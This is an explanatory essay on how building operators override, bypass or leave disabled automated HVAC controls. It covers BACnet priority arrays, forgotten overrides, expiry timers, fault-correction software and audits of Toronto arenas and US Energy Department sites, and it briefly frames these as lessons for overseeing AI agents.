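# Why Building Operators Override Automated Controls, and What AI Oversight Can Learn

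## How automated building control works and who runs it

A building automation system is the network of sensors, controllers and software that runs a building's heating, cooling and ventilation, and often its lighting. Offices, hospitals and universities have used these systems for decades. The equipment starts, stops and adjusts itself, but people can intervene at almost every point, and they often do so without telling anyone. For example, facility staff can set a fan to run at midnight, and an office worker can block a vent. Their reasons are relevant to AI oversight because companies now give multi-step tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that act on other systems, and people can also switch off or work around the checks on those agents.

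Buildings account for about a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Control Challenges and Opportunities in Building Automation* (Bortoff, Eisenhower and colleagues, 2023). Heating, ventilation and air conditioning are their largest use of energy. This equipment keeps rooms at a tolerable temperature and replaces some of the indoor air with outdoor air.

### One air handler, one day

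In a large office building, both jobs depend on the air handler, a cabinet that holds a fan, filters, a heating coil and a cooling coil. Ducts carry its air to terminal units, which are boxes near the rooms. Each terminal unit has a damper, a movable plate that lets more or less air through, and many also have a small heating coil. Each terminal unit serves one zone, which is a room or a few rooms that share a temperature sensor.

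A schedule sets when the system runs each day. In a sample schedule from ASHRAE (2020), the American engineering society that publishes the standard control sequences known as Guideline 36, an office floor with fifteen terminal units runs from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Saturdays, and is off on Sundays and holidays. Suppose that one air handler serves only this floor, and that it is a cold Tuesday in January.

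The fan starts well before seven because a floor that has cooled all night needs time to warm up. The automation system calculates how much time each zone needs from its current temperature, its setpoint for working hours (the target value a controller tries to hold), the outdoor temperature and a factor for how quickly the zone gains heat. The guideline caps the result at three hours. In its older sequence, every zone started warming up when the first one reached its start time. Fans and boilers could then run near full load, and that burst could set the building's peak demand for the billing period and raise its electricity bill. ASHRAE (2024) changed the sequence so that each zone moves to its daytime setpoint at its own start time.

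By seven the feedback loops are at work. A feedback loop measures something, compares the reading with the setpoint and moves a piece of equipment to shrink the difference. The wall thermostat that turns a furnace on and off is one of the oldest and simplest examples. Most loops in an air handling system are smoother than that. If *e* is the difference between the reading and the setpoint, a common controller computes its command *u* as

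*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ · *e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ · ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t*

where *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ are constants that someone tunes when the system goes in. The first term answers to the error at this moment. The second adds up past error, so that if a room stays too warm the command keeps growing until the damper is wide open.

Loops also affect one another. When the afternoon sun warms a row of offices, their dampers open, the pressure in the duct drops, and a second loop speeds up the fan to restore it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Example Application*, a simulation of one floor of a Chicago office building, also adjusts the pressure setpoint until at least one damper is 90% open, so that the fan runs only as fast as the room that needs the most air requires. This saves energy, but it lets one room determine the fan speed for the whole floor. If somebody blocks the vent in that room, the room stays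 warm, its damper opens fully, and the pressure setpoint rises for every room.

Valves on the two coils regulate the temperature of the air leaving the air handler, and another set of dampers mixes fresh air with air returning from the rooms. Some buildings also have occupancy sensors, usually motion detectors, which turn off the lights or relax the setpoints in a room that appears empty.

Alarms alert a person when a condition is outside its limits. Lawrence Berkeley's engineers found that the draft of Guideline 36 they tested did not protect the heating coil from freezing when very cold outdoor air entered the mix. They recommended adding a sensor behind the coil. Below 4°C, the controller would open the heating valve, start the coil's pump and send a frost alarm. Above 6°C, it would close the valve but, by design, keep the pump running until a person reset the alarm by hand.

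When the scheduled working day ends at seven in the evening, the fan stops and the heating setpoint drops, say from 21°C to 16°C. This drop is called the night setback. If more than four zones then stay below the lower setpoint for five minutes, the air handler restarts to keep the building from getting too cold to warm up by morning.

The 2024 revision also fixed a fault in this routine. The older version stopped night heating only when every room was 1°C above its night setpoint, but the controllers held rooms at the setpoint, so they never got warm enough for the heating to stop. The revised sequence raises the target by 2°C while night heating runs. An operator who found the old version still heating an empty floor at night would have had good reason to shut it off by hand, even though it followed a published standard.

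### From the equipment controller to the supervisory controller

Bortoff and colleagues divide building control into three layers, though they acknowledge that the division is somewhat arbitrary. In the bottom layer, equipment controllers run the feedback loops just described. The middle layer coordinates machines. It turns on chillers in an efficient order, runs start-up and shut-down sequences, and generates many of the alarms. The top layer is the building-wide software, which handles occupancy schedules, data collection and links to fire and security systems.

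A supervisory controller is software that sets targets for the lower-level controllers that run the equipment. On a hot day, it might lower the target temperature, or setpoint, for the supply air, and a lower-level control loop would then adjust a valve to reach it. If someone changes the setpoint, the loop keeps working toward the new target. But if someone fixes the valve at half open, the loop can no longer move it, and the supervisory controller may keep issuing targets that have no effect.

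Most supervisory control consists of rules that engineers wrote in advance. Two newer methods are model predictive control and reinforcement learning. Model predictive control uses a model of the building to plan some hours ahead within limits on temperature and equipment, for example by cooling a floor before a hot afternoon. It carries out the first step of the plan, takes new measurements and plans again. A reinforcement learning controller tries actions, in a simulation or in the building itself, and shifts toward those whose measured results score well, usually on a combination of energy use and comfort.

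Even ordinary rules make a large difference to energy use. In the Lawrence Berkeley simulation, a building used around 30% less electricity for heating, cooling and fans under Guideline 36 than under an older ASHRAE sequence with identical equipment. The engineers who ran the simulation found the guideline hard to program, and they discovered some of their programming errors and misreadings only by testing the controls on a simulated building, which contractors on site rarely have.

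Only about 13% of US commercial buildings of up to 50,000 square feet had automation systems for heating and cooling, according to older federal survey data cited in *Commercial Building Sensors and Controls Systems* (Maisha, Trenbath and Meyer, 2023). What follows therefore mainly concerns larger buildings, where someone's job is to run the equipment.

### The people

Several parties shape a building's controls before anyone moves in. Zhou's *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36* describes a process in which a mechanical engineer specifies the sequences, a controls contractor programs them, a commissioning agent tests the result, and the operator receives training and takes over. In practice, owners of small buildings often skip the engineer and the independent testing, and contractors under time pressure often copy sequences from their last job. Engineers often have no access to the manufacturer's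 programming tools, so they may be unable to read the program written from their specification.

Operators, the facility staff or contractors who run the equipment, inherit a control system that is already set up. They monitor the equipment through screens and trend logs. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, teaches operators to find waste in existing buildings. To check schedules, it recommends recording fan status, duct pressure, damper position and air temperatures every 5 to 30 minutes. PNNL (2012) tells trainees to look in those records for fans that run around the clock and nights without a temperature setback.

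Operators and energy managers set the hours of the air handlers, the default room temperatures and the flow of outdoor air. *How Occupants Affect Building Operators' Decision-Making* (Afroz, Hobson and colleagues, 2020), which drew on 17 interviews in five organizations, found that they base these settings largely on assumptions about who is in the building and what those people like. Each interviewee looked after between five and 160 buildings, and nobody responsible for 160 can know every floor. The energy manager typically monitors consumption across many sites, and may see that a building used too much energy in March without seeing which command caused it.

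A contractor's controls technician knows the system in depth and can change its program, which many operators cannot, but then leaves for another job. Zhou's interviews in Minnesota suggest that this leaves a gap in expertise. Operators there liked the aims of Guideline 36 but lacked the training to troubleshoot it without the risk of accidentally disabling its energy-saving features.

Occupants, who live or work in the building but don't run its equipment, see only one room. They may have a window, a blind or a thermostat, though the thermostat may allow only a narrow range of adjustment or none. For *Communication Breakdown*, Ruiz, Day and colleagues interviewed 72 operators in seven countries in 2020. Some said they had taken control away from occupants after past interventions upset the system or colleagues could not agree on a temperature. Occupants without a working control have no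 legitimate option except to complain.

Occupants' complaints eventually reach an operator who can change the settings. They may come in person, by phone, through an online portal or through a tenant's administrators. Many operators told Ruiz and colleagues that they heard of a problem only once it had escalated. The study includes only operators' accounts, and occupants might say that they had complained earlier and heard nothing back. *The missing link which was already there* (2008), a study of four non-residential buildings, describes operators as mediators between users and the technology who can improve efficiency with or without advanced equipment.

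In US commercial buildings, the owner pays the energy bill more often than the tenant does, under a lease that includes utilities in the rent (Mooney, 2024). E2e, a research group in energy economics, points out that a tenant with such a lease pays nothing extra for using more energy. So neither the office worker who turns up the heat nor the operator who agrees to it personally pays for the extra energy. Still, operators do not always put comfort first. Some of those whom Ruiz and colleagues interviewed named energy or emissions targets as their main duty, and a few regarded comfort as outside their job.

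### Override, bypass, disuse and misuse

An override is a human command that takes precedence over the automatic one. For example, if a tenant has a meeting until ten, the operator can command the fan to keep running after its scheduled stop. The system is designed to allow this. BACnet, a common communication standard for buildings, uses a ranked list of command slots, called the priority array, to determine which command takes effect.

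A bypass is any way of making a control ineffective, whether by disabling it, disconnecting it or working around it. It need not involve the software. With the blocked vents that Ruiz and colleagues describe, for example, the terminal unit still opens its damper, but the air doesn't get through.

Either one becomes a silent override when the people responsible for the automation do not learn of it, even if nobody meant to hide it. Ruiz and colleagues also mention occupants who trick their thermostats. If someone warms the sensor with a desk lamp to get more cooling, the log shows what looks like an ordinary event, a warm room receiving cold air. The operator's evening command can also be silent, for example if the operator is a contractor who enters it on a Friday, tells nobody and does not come back.

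Parasuraman and Riley defined disuse, misuse and abuse in a 1997 paper on people and automation in general. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Misuse is overreliance, which includes failing to monitor the automation and going along with it when it is wrong. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people left running it. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse encourages both disuse and misuse.

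Zhou reports a likely case of disuse from a small Minnesota library. The contractor programmed most of Guideline 36, but nobody ever enabled the setback and warm-up modes, and electricity use rose by 2.8% after the upgrade, adjusted for weather. The heating coils in the rooms were also too weak, so the operators had to supply air as warm as 90°F in winter. Setback would probably have saved energy there, but a building with such weak coils may recover slowly from a cold night.

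The calculation that started the fan on that January morning can also illustrate misuse. ASHRAE warns that an outdoor sensor mounted in the air handler's intake often reads high while the unit is off, because indoor air leaks out past the damper. If the reading is too high, the system allows too little time for heating, and the floor is cold at seven. An operator who sees this for a week but leaves the start time alone because the computer calculated it is misusing the automation.

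That last case leaves no override to find, so misuse is harder to count than a fan left on by hand. Override and bypass describe what a person did, while disuse and misuse also judge whether it was right. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), a study of naval sonar operators, defines misuse as relying on automation that should not be used and disuse as underusing automation that should be. To make that judgment, someone has to know what the automation would have done and whether it would have been better. Parasuraman and Riley counted voluntarily disengaging automation as part of its ordinary use, so an operator who switches off a controller with a broken sensor has overridden it without committing disuse or misuse.

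## How an override is made, why it stays in place and how it is released

To override a valve from a workstation, an operator selects it on the screen, types a value and confirms. A time schedule, an energy-saving program and a visiting technician may also be commanding the valve, and the commands' ranks in BACnet's priority array determine which one takes effect.

### The priority array

In building controls, a point is any value that the system reads or commands, such as the position of a valve or the target temperature of the air leaving an air handler. A point that accepts competing commands has an array of 16 slots, ranked from 1 (highest) to 16. Each slot holds either a value or NULL, which marks it as empty. The point takes the value in the highest-ranking slot that isn't empty.

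By convention, each kind of command has its own slot. In one widely sold system, according to Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022), slots 1 and 2 are for life safety, slot 8 is for an operator's manual override, slot 10 is one of several that each site can assign, and slot 15 is for schedules. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a command sent without a rank goes to slot 16, where a command in any other slot outranks it. Sites can depart from most of these assignments. The standard's names for the slots only suggest how to use them, according to *BACnet*, a guide from Chipkin, a company that connects building systems.

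Suppose an optimizer, a supervisory controller that looks for the cheapest way to cool a building, sets the temperature of the air leaving an air handler. Shortly after eight, it writes 55°F to slot 10. At eleven, a crowded meeting room is too warm, so the operator writes 52°F to slot 8.

| Time | What happens | Slot 8 | Slot 10 | Value in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | No commands yet | empty | empty | 60°F (default) |
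| 8:05 | Optimizer writes 55°F | empty | 55°F | 55°F |
| 11:00 | Operator writes 52°F | 52°F | 55°F | 52°F |
| 12:00 | Optimizer writes 57°F | 52°F | 57°F | 52°F |
| 15:00 | Operator clears slot 8 | empty | 57°F | 57°F |
| 19:00 | Optimizer clears slot 10 | empty | empty | 60°F (default) |

The operator ends the override by writing NULL to slot 8. The point then takes 57°F, the value slot 10 holds by then, rather than returning to 55°F, the value in force when the operator stepped in. When the optimizer clears its own slot in the evening, the whole array is empty and the point takes a default value, which BACnet calls Relinquish_Default. The default gives the equipment a target when no person or program is commanding it, but it can be badly out of date because it has no effect while any slot is full.

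An empty slot is different from a zero, which is a command. On a valve, a zero in slot 8 would mean fully closed. WinCC OA's *Command Priorization* describes control software that cannot express NULL as a value and needs a separate flag to clear a slot.

At noon the optimizer received a confirmation for a command that changed nothing. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (Verush, 2026) gives an example from real equipment, a lighting controller in a Swiss teaching testbed. A command in slot 2 was holding a group of lamps at 100. Verush wrote 50 to slot 8, and the tool returned "Property was updated." Under BACnet's rule the lamps would have stayed at 100. An optimizer that checks only for the confirmation therefore cannot detect that a person has overridden it. It has to read back the value in force and the slot it came from.

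Old hardware can cause a similar problem. *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software* (Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) describes a controller that did not accept commands from outside software. The researchers suspect someone had disabled the lower priorities to reduce wear on a memory chip that can be erased only a limited number of times.

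Slot 8 holds a single value, and all the operators share it. If a second operator writes 58°F there because another floor is cold, it replaces the first operator's 52°F. If the second operator later clears the slot, neither command remains, even though the meeting room may still be full. Chipkin adds that one device can release a command that another device made. According to Chipkin, a restart also empties every slot, so a power cut could end an override that somebody still needs.

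Programs can leave commands behind too. If the optimizer's server crashes at noon, 57°F stays in slot 10 until something clears it. *Quiver* (2016), which describes a system for running control experiments in a university building, reports that the facilities department assigned the researchers a fixed priority level, which they had to release after each experiment so that normal control could resume. For optimizers that run all year, Granderson and colleagues recommend a heartbeat, a signal that the outside software sends with each update. If the heartbeat stops, the building's own control sequences take over.

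By default, a person's command has no such safeguard. According to EnOcean's documentation for the SmartServer controller, a scheduled command clears its slot when the scheduled event ends, but a manual command stays until someone presses a button marked Relinquish.

### Ways around the array

An operator in a hurry, or an occupant with no access to the software, can get a similar result without it. Some use a hand-off-auto switch, a selector on the machine or its motor drive that can take the machine out of automatic control. Occupants can also press an after-hours button, usually on a wall, to run the system outside its schedule.

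| Route | What the automation software can see | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Command in slot 8 | The value and its rank | When someone clears the slot |
| After-hours button | That the equipment is running, but rarely who asked | When its timer runs out |
| Hand-off-auto switch | The switch position, if someone connected that signal | When someone turns it back |
| Widened schedule | Equipment running exactly on schedule | When someone edits the schedule again |
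| Edited setpoint | The new value | When someone edits it again |
| Blocked or heated sensor | A plausible temperature | When someone clears the obstruction |
| Equipment never connected | Nothing | When someone connects it |

The automation system runs a machine when its selector is on "auto". On "hand", the machine runs without the system, typically at a constant speed. Cx Associates' *The Hand-Off-Auto (HOA) Switch and Efficiency* (2014) describes an engineer who received a chiller plant's alarms by phone and had seen none all summer. On a visit, the engineer found all four water pumps on "hand" and running near full speed. The pumps totaled 70 horsepower and may have run that way for months. An operator had apparently switched them to "hand" during a problem earlier in the season. The chiller itself was still very efficient, so the plant appeared to be running well from a distance. A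 pump's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a pump left at full speed when 80% would be enough uses about twice the power it needs.

Some controllers do report the switch. One of Beckhoff's software packages puts a manual override made at the equipment in slot 7 of the array by default and one made remotely in slot 8, so anyone who reads the array can tell where to release the override.

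Widening a schedule is harder to notice than writing a manual command, because the priority array afterward shows only the schedule's normal command. If a fan stops at seven on weekdays and one Thursday meeting will run until ten, an operator could write a command to slot 8 or change the weekday stop time to ten. Both keep the meeting room ventilated, but if nobody changes the schedule back, the fan runs three extra hours every weekday, or about 780 hours a year.

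To detect this, software needs a record of the building's intended hours. Granderson and colleagues report a test in which a program compared a rooftop unit's fan with a reference schedule of 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. and added up the time they disagreed. More than five hours of disagreement in two days counted as a fault, so a single late evening would not have triggered it. The testers then deliberately altered the schedule, so that among other changes the unit started at 2 a.m. on Thursday and at midnight on Friday. Early on Thursday the total passed five hours, and on Friday, once the program had processed two days of data, it restored the schedule.

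Edited setpoints raise the same difficulty. Many have no priority array, since manufacturers can choose whether to provide one. Chipkin explains that without an array, the last write replaces the earlier one. There is then no slot to clear and no earlier value to restore, so the new number can be checked only against a written policy. One site that Granderson and colleagues studied allowed cooling setpoints from 72°F to 80°F and heating setpoints from 65°F to 72°F. A check of 250 terminal units found 30 cases outside those limits, and the two shown in the paper were automatically returned to 72°F one morning before 7:30. The check does not distinguish a careless edit from a deliberate one, such as a lower setpoint for a room full of computers.

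Blocked sensors are the hardest problem to detect from a workstation, because the reading is accurate but doesn't represent the room. *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems* (Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal, 2016) reports that refrigerators and other appliances block thermostats and air vents, and that operators have trouble recognizing this from the software. A technician in the same study complained of people who set the air conditioning to about 69°F while running 1,500-watt heaters at their desks. In the data, that office just appears to need a lot of cooling. New equipment that nobody connected, as happened in Toronto, produces no data.

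### How a temporary override becomes permanent

Most of what is known about forgotten overrides comes from people's accounts of their work. Balaji and colleagues asked ten regular users of building management software to describe their work, interviewing eight of them in person. Most worked for four universities and a county, which together ran more than 870 buildings. The others were a manufacturer's technician and an energy consultant. The researchers identified seven problems from the interviews, including forgotten overrides.

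Operators often override a setting to make a repair, and they frequently forget to release the override. The consultant called this "extremely common" and described a typical case. Someone switches a motor drive to manual, intending to come back, but is then too busy to fix the underlying problem, and "it just stays for weeks or years."

Several of the study's other findings help explain why overrides stay in place. All ten participants said they had too few staff and too little money for the problems they had to handle. An override usually stops the complaint that led to it, and then nothing prompts anyone to return. The software might have reminded them, but one operator's screen showed more than 100,000 accumulated alerts. The systems stored only a limited number of past operator actions, so the record of who made an override could disappear while the override remained. They also had no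 place for notes. At one of the universities, the system kept sensor data for only three days, after which nobody could look up how the equipment had behaved before the override.

A successor who finds 52°F in slot 8 may therefore not know who put it there or why. It might be left over from a meeting last spring or be compensating for a broken valve. Releasing it could bring back a fault the successor doesn't know about, while leaving it brings no complaints, so a cautious successor will tend to leave it. The reason becomes harder to recover with each change of staff.

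Ten interviews can show that this happens but not how often, and "weeks or years" is one consultant's recollection. In *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (ASHRAE Journal, 2021), the researcher Brent Huchuk describes a study of a large set of data from smart thermostats in homes. Only a small group of users kept their thermostats permanently overridden and never changed the setpoint. Overrides also affected how long the equipment ran less than people often assume. These findings may not apply to building operators, because people who override a thermostat at home live with the result and usually pay for it, while an operator with a hundred buildings may never see the affected room again.

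### How many overrides stand at once

A standing override is one still in force, whether or not its reason still holds. The number of them depends on how often people make overrides and how long each one lasts. If both stay steady over time, the average number standing is

*N* = *λ* · *W*

where *λ* is the number of new overrides per week and *W* is their average duration in weeks.

If a building's operators make five overrides a week and release each one after two days, or 2/7 of a week, then *N* = 5 × 2/7, or about 1.4. Suppose instead that they forget one in ten, and that each forgotten override lasts 26 weeks before someone finds it. The overrides released on time contribute 4.5 × 2/7, or about 1.3, and the forgotten ones contribute 0.5 × 26, or 13. About 14 overrides now stand at any time, ten times as many as before.

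These inputs are invented, but they show how much a small share of long overrides can matter. The operators in this building release nine out of ten overrides promptly, yet an inspector who visits on a given day will find about 13 forgotten overrides and one current one, and may conclude that the operators never release overrides.

The same arithmetic helps in choosing a remedy. If the operators released their ordinary overrides after one day instead of two, the number in place at any time would fall only from 14.3 to 13.6. If management pressed them to make half as many overrides of every kind, the number would fall to about 7, but people would lose many overrides they needed. If someone caught each forgotten override after a week, the number would fall below two without anyone having to make fewer overrides.

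### Expiry times and alarms

The simplest way to shorten forgotten overrides is to make them end automatically. Some energy codes already require this for after-hours use. The code published by the Washington State Legislature calls for a manual override that runs the system for up to two hours, though it also accepts a two-hour timer or an occupancy sensor. California's 2022 code has a similar rule with a four-hour limit, according to Energy Code Ace.

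Cx Associates proposes something similar for operators. A physical button beside the equipment, as easy to reach as the hand-off-auto switch, would override the equipment through the software, and the override would expire after, say, 24 hours. Operators could adjust the period within a set range. The engineer who proposed the button insists that operators must remain able to override equipment quickly, and offers the idea as an imperfect one, without a trial to support it.

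An expiry time can do harm when the reason for the override outlasts it. For example, an operator might shut an outdoor air damper in January because the heating coil behind it has failed. If the override expires at three in the morning, the damper opens and freezing air reaches the coil. For an override like this, the time limit should trigger a prompt to the operator, with an easy way to renew. By renewing, the operator also states that the reason still holds. If renewing is a nuisance, though, operators can use the switch on the machine instead, and an override made there never expires.

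An alternative is to raise an alarm whenever equipment is out of automatic control, but Cx Associates doubts this would work because many operators already get more alarms than they can handle. Another alarm would have done little to help the operator with 100,000 alerts.

### Recorded reasons and a price on the screen

BACnet can now record more of an override's history than the systems that Balaji and colleagues examined. It has properties for the source and time of the command in each slot, which ASHRAE clarified in a 2024 interpretation of the standard. The source is a device or network address, so it may identify a workstation but not the person using it.

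Audit logs can fill that gap. In Siemens' *Device Audit Logs*, each entry can include the time, the value before and after the change, the user's ID and a comment. Someone has to enable the logging, ensure the device has enough storage, arrange for the entries to be collected and write the comments. A short comment such as "reheat valve stuck, part ordered" would let the next operator check whether the override is still needed. A recorded reason is therefore more useful than an expiry time for overrides that ought to last. Balaji and colleagues suggest such notes so that an energy manager could see, for example, that an override is in place for a repair. They did not test whether busy operators would write them.

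An energy manager in their study also suggested showing operators the cost as soon as they make an override, with the message "This is going to cost the university $40,000 this year, are you sure?" This idea, too, came from an interview and was not tested in an experiment. The figure assumes that the override will last all year. A normal override that is released after two days would cost about $220, so the warning would overstate its cost by a factor of about 180. Operators would probably learn to click past the warning, or would hesitate over overrides that were worth making. A cost per day would be accurate for both short and long overrides, and the software could show the running total after a week, when the override is more likely to have been forgotten.

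### Named after-hours bookings in Auckland

One remedy was measured at 152 Fanshawe Street, an office building of about 6,500 square meters in Auckland, New Zealand. When the property company PMG Funds bought it in 2021, tenants who stayed late pressed a button that could run the heating and cooling for up to twelve hours. Nobody could tell who had pressed it. PMG replaced the buttons with an online booking system that required a named user, set a default time limit and sent monthly reports by tenant and floor. According to Buildings' *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot*, the average monthly electricity intensity of after-hours heating and cooling fell by 48% after the change, based on 34 months of data.

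The article's author is the managing director of OpSys Solutions, which sells the booking system as 7NOX. 7NOX's web page for the white paper behind the figure, *Your building tracks energy. It doesn't track this*, confirms that the evidence comes from one building. There was no similar building without the system to compare it with.

PMG also corrected the metering there, replaced a fresh-air handler, installed LED lighting and gave staff a better view of the automation system. The article reports that the site's total energy use fell by 11.8% from 2022 to 2023. But the booking system started only in October 2023, according to *152 Fanshawe Street* (2024), an earlier case study from the seller, 7NOX. The booking system can account for little of that drop, so something else was already reducing the building's energy use.

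That case study reported a smaller fall in after-hours use, 38%. It compared the three months before the launch with May to July 2024, and heating needs may differ between those times of year. The new system also billed tenants for their own after-hours use, whereas the earlier billing had been inaccurate. So naming the user, limiting the time, reporting the use and charging for it all began at the same time.

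The time limit may explain most of the fall. Under the old system, a tenant who needed two extra hours could start a twelve-hour run. Booking two hours instead cuts the running time by 83%, even if the tenant works just as late and does not care whose name is on the request. The seller attributes the result to accountability, but a new timer on the old anonymous button might have achieved much of it. It is also unclear whether tenants went without air they needed. The case study says they were more satisfied but gives no survey and no count of requests. Tenants who have to give their names and pay may book fewer hours because they no longer run the system in an empty office, or because they put up with a stuffy one.

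### Software that finds the override and a person who releases it

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has tested a remedy that lets operators make overrides and checks for any they have forgotten to release. *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (Pritoni, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the first field tests, which ran in four buildings between late 2019 and early 2021. One of the seven faults the researchers tried to correct was "override not released", in which an operator intends a short override but forgets to end it.

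The team imposed this fault on seven pieces of equipment in Vancouver and Atlanta. In one test, they switched a room's setpoint mode from automatic to manual on August 20. The software detected the change and, after the facility manager triggered the correction, switched the mode back at 6 p.m. the next day. All the releases worked. The team had planted the faults, so they already knew that each override was unwanted. The study therefore shows that software can release an override, but not that it can recognize a forgotten one.

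On the screen, the facility manager could either approve the return to the recommended value or confirm that the current value was correct, in which case it became the new recommended value. An operator with a good reason for 52°F could therefore make that the new recommendation and not have to defend the same override again the next week. Just before restoring a recommended value, the program also checked whether the current value had changed since it found the fault. If somebody had adjusted it, the program left it alone and recorded why in a log.

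The team also interviewed seven software providers and two facility managers. The interviewees saw the benefit for buildings with few staff, but building owners and operators worried about outsiders changing settings remotely, especially in military and healthcare buildings. The interviewees recommended that on-site staff confirm each correction. The designers plan to let managers approve some corrections automatically once they trust the software, which would remove the operator's chance to object to those corrections.

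Granderson and colleagues (2026) describe an override on a chilled water valve. Before the override, the valve was fully open but the air was still not cold enough. Shortly after 2 p.m. on August 1, someone set the valve to stay partly open, which made the problem worse. By about 9 a.m. the next day, the software had diagnosed the override, and an operator authorized its release. The valve opened fully again and the air became colder.

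That override lasted about 19 hours, whereas the consultant described overrides that lasted weeks or years. The test measured no energy savings, and a single case cannot establish a success rate. Granderson and colleagues do not report why someone limited the valve. It may have been a mistake or a deliberate attempt to leave more chilled water for other parts of the building. The software could detect only that the override existed and that the air was too warm. The operator who authorized the release was in a position to find out why the valve had been limited.

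Granderson and colleagues recommend that software of this kind read the priority array, flag any override that has lasted longer than a set time and leave the final decision to the staff. If the operator with the crowded meeting room had forgotten to clear slot 8, the software would find the 52°F value still there the following week. It would not find the four pumps on "hand" unless someone had connected their switches to the automation system.

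## How often building controls are found disabled

Someone has to visit a building to count the bypasses that software misses. Toronto's city auditors made such visits after the city automated its ice arenas.

### The Toronto arenas

In June 2007, Toronto finished an energy retrofit of 89 arenas. It cost 9.9 million Canadian dollars, including about $3.3 million for building automation systems, according to the Toronto Auditor General's Office's *Review of the Energy Retrofit Program at Community Centres and Arenas* (2012). The rest paid for measures such as insulation, better lighting and draft stops on doors. The automation lit and heated rooms to match each arena's program of activities and ran the ice-cooling equipment only when the ice reached a set temperature. The city wanted staff to intervene as little as possible because it expected that to save the most energy.

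The auditors examined the period from July 2007 to June 2011. They interviewed staff, visited sites and read records, and found that many staff were disabling the automation to get "a more stable operating environment". Some had bypassed it entirely and others only in part.

Most of the front-line staff interviewed had serious concerns about the system. It developed faults they could not fix, and they had little support. Repairs generally needed an outside company, which was slow and expensive, and the original business plans included no money for maintenance. In 2010 the city hired an experienced automation technician, but mainly for its civic centers, and arena staff could get the technician's help only in a limited number of cases.

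The city had trained staff on the system, but many facilities lost up to 30% of them each year, and their replacements did not get the training they needed. At that rate, if everyone was equally likely to leave, only about a third of those first trained would remain after three years. Even trained staff could not solve many of the problems.

Members of the public complained about dim lighting, cold rooms and poor ice, and staff blamed the automation. Some arenas lost revenue when equipment malfunctions forced them to cancel events. Staff also often left new equipment unconnected, partly because they doubted they could deal with the system's faults. As a result, the share of a building under automated control could shrink each year even if nobody switched the system off.

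The auditors did not say how many people or sites they meant by "many." The city council's audit committee asked for a number that July, and staff supplied one in October in the City of Toronto's *Status Update on Building Automation Systems in Arenas* (2012). They had surveyed 57 sites. The automation was fully operational at 34 and running with some features disabled at the other 23 (40%). Staff expected every arena to have a fully operational system by February 2013.

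The retrofit had covered 89 facilities, so the survey left out about 32. The share of all 89 with something disabled could be anywhere from 26%, if the automation was fully operational at every omitted facility, to 62%, if it was fully operational at none of them. The staff report also does not list the disabled features, and a site where someone had turned off one lighting schedule counts the same as a site where staff ran the ice plant by hand.

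### Disabled controls and a savings target that staff say they met

The city had borrowed the money for the retrofit and planned to repay it over ten years from lower energy bills. It therefore cut each facility's operating budget in advance by the amount it expected the facility to save. An arena that saved less than that had to find the difference elsewhere.

Ted Reeve Arena was expected to save $33,645 a year. Staff showed that it was saving only $6,400, about a fifth of that, and the city reduced the budget cut accordingly. The auditors knew of no other arena that had obtained such a correction and warned that this one might not be typical. They did not attribute its shortfall to disabled automation, and the original estimate may have been too high.

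The October report gives a better result for the arena project as a whole, with staff calculating savings of $1,405,624, about 14% above the target of $1,238,325. Seven months earlier, the auditors had concluded that the retrofit saved energy but that nobody had reliably measured how much. The city's energy database contained data-entry errors, mistakes in the base year used for comparison, and impossible negative consumption figures for some facilities. The contractor had reported meeting its savings guarantee, but city staff had not verified the contractor's analysis.

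Officials agreed to review the database to quantify the savings properly. They expected to finish by June 2013, according to the City of Toronto's *Management's Response to the Auditor General's Review of the Energy Retrofit Program*. Eight months before that review was due to end, staff announced that they had met the target. They may have corrected the arenas' data before the announcement, but they gave no results for individual arenas and no margin of error.

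They adjusted the figure for weather, the number of billing days and changes in how the facilities operated. The last adjustment can be reasonable, since an arena that keeps its ice for an extra month will use more energy however good its controls are. But if staff also counted running equipment by hand as a change in operation, the result would leave out the extra energy used because controls were disabled.

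Even if the total is right, it covers much more than automation. About two thirds of the money went on other measures, such as insulation, which saves energy whether or not the automation is running. A large saving at one arena can also offset a shortfall at another. The evidence indicates that staff had disabled some automation at a substantial share of the arenas, and that the retrofit saved energy anyway. It does not show how much energy the disabled features would have saved, or whether an arena that kept its ice and bookings by running equipment by hand was worse off.

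Ottawa's energy unit usually estimated savings by comparing the rated consumption of old and new equipment, according to the Ottawa Office of the Auditor General's *Audit of Recreation, Cultural and Facility Services Department* (2019). These estimates could not be used to detect disabled controls, because they would be the same whether staff used the new equipment's controls or switched them off.

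### Unused night setbacks at US government sites

*The Department of Energy's Opportunity for Energy Savings* (2009), an audit by the U.S. Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, covers 55 buildings at four of the department's sites. Federal rules required agencies to cut heating and cooling outside working hours, and all 55 buildings had, or had once had, controls for this night setback. But 35 of them (64%) were not using it.

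In 20 of the 35 buildings, the setback was available and nobody used it. In the other 15, the equipment had deteriorated or nobody had ever enabled it. At the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, the owner of two leased buildings had never bought the software the setback needed. At Los Alamos, the managers of two large buildings said that operators and tenants had not been trained in it. At Oak Ridge, the control system for two buildings failed in 2008, and the laboratory chose not to replace it because it was planning wider energy measures.

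The auditors describe only one clear case of people trying the setback and then turning it off. Staff at Oak Ridge's Research Office Building stopped using it because it disturbed the air pressure, which made doors hard to open in the morning. Stuck doors and missing software are both plausible reasons for not using setbacks, though the auditors wrote that they could find "no plausible reason" for the general lack of interest.

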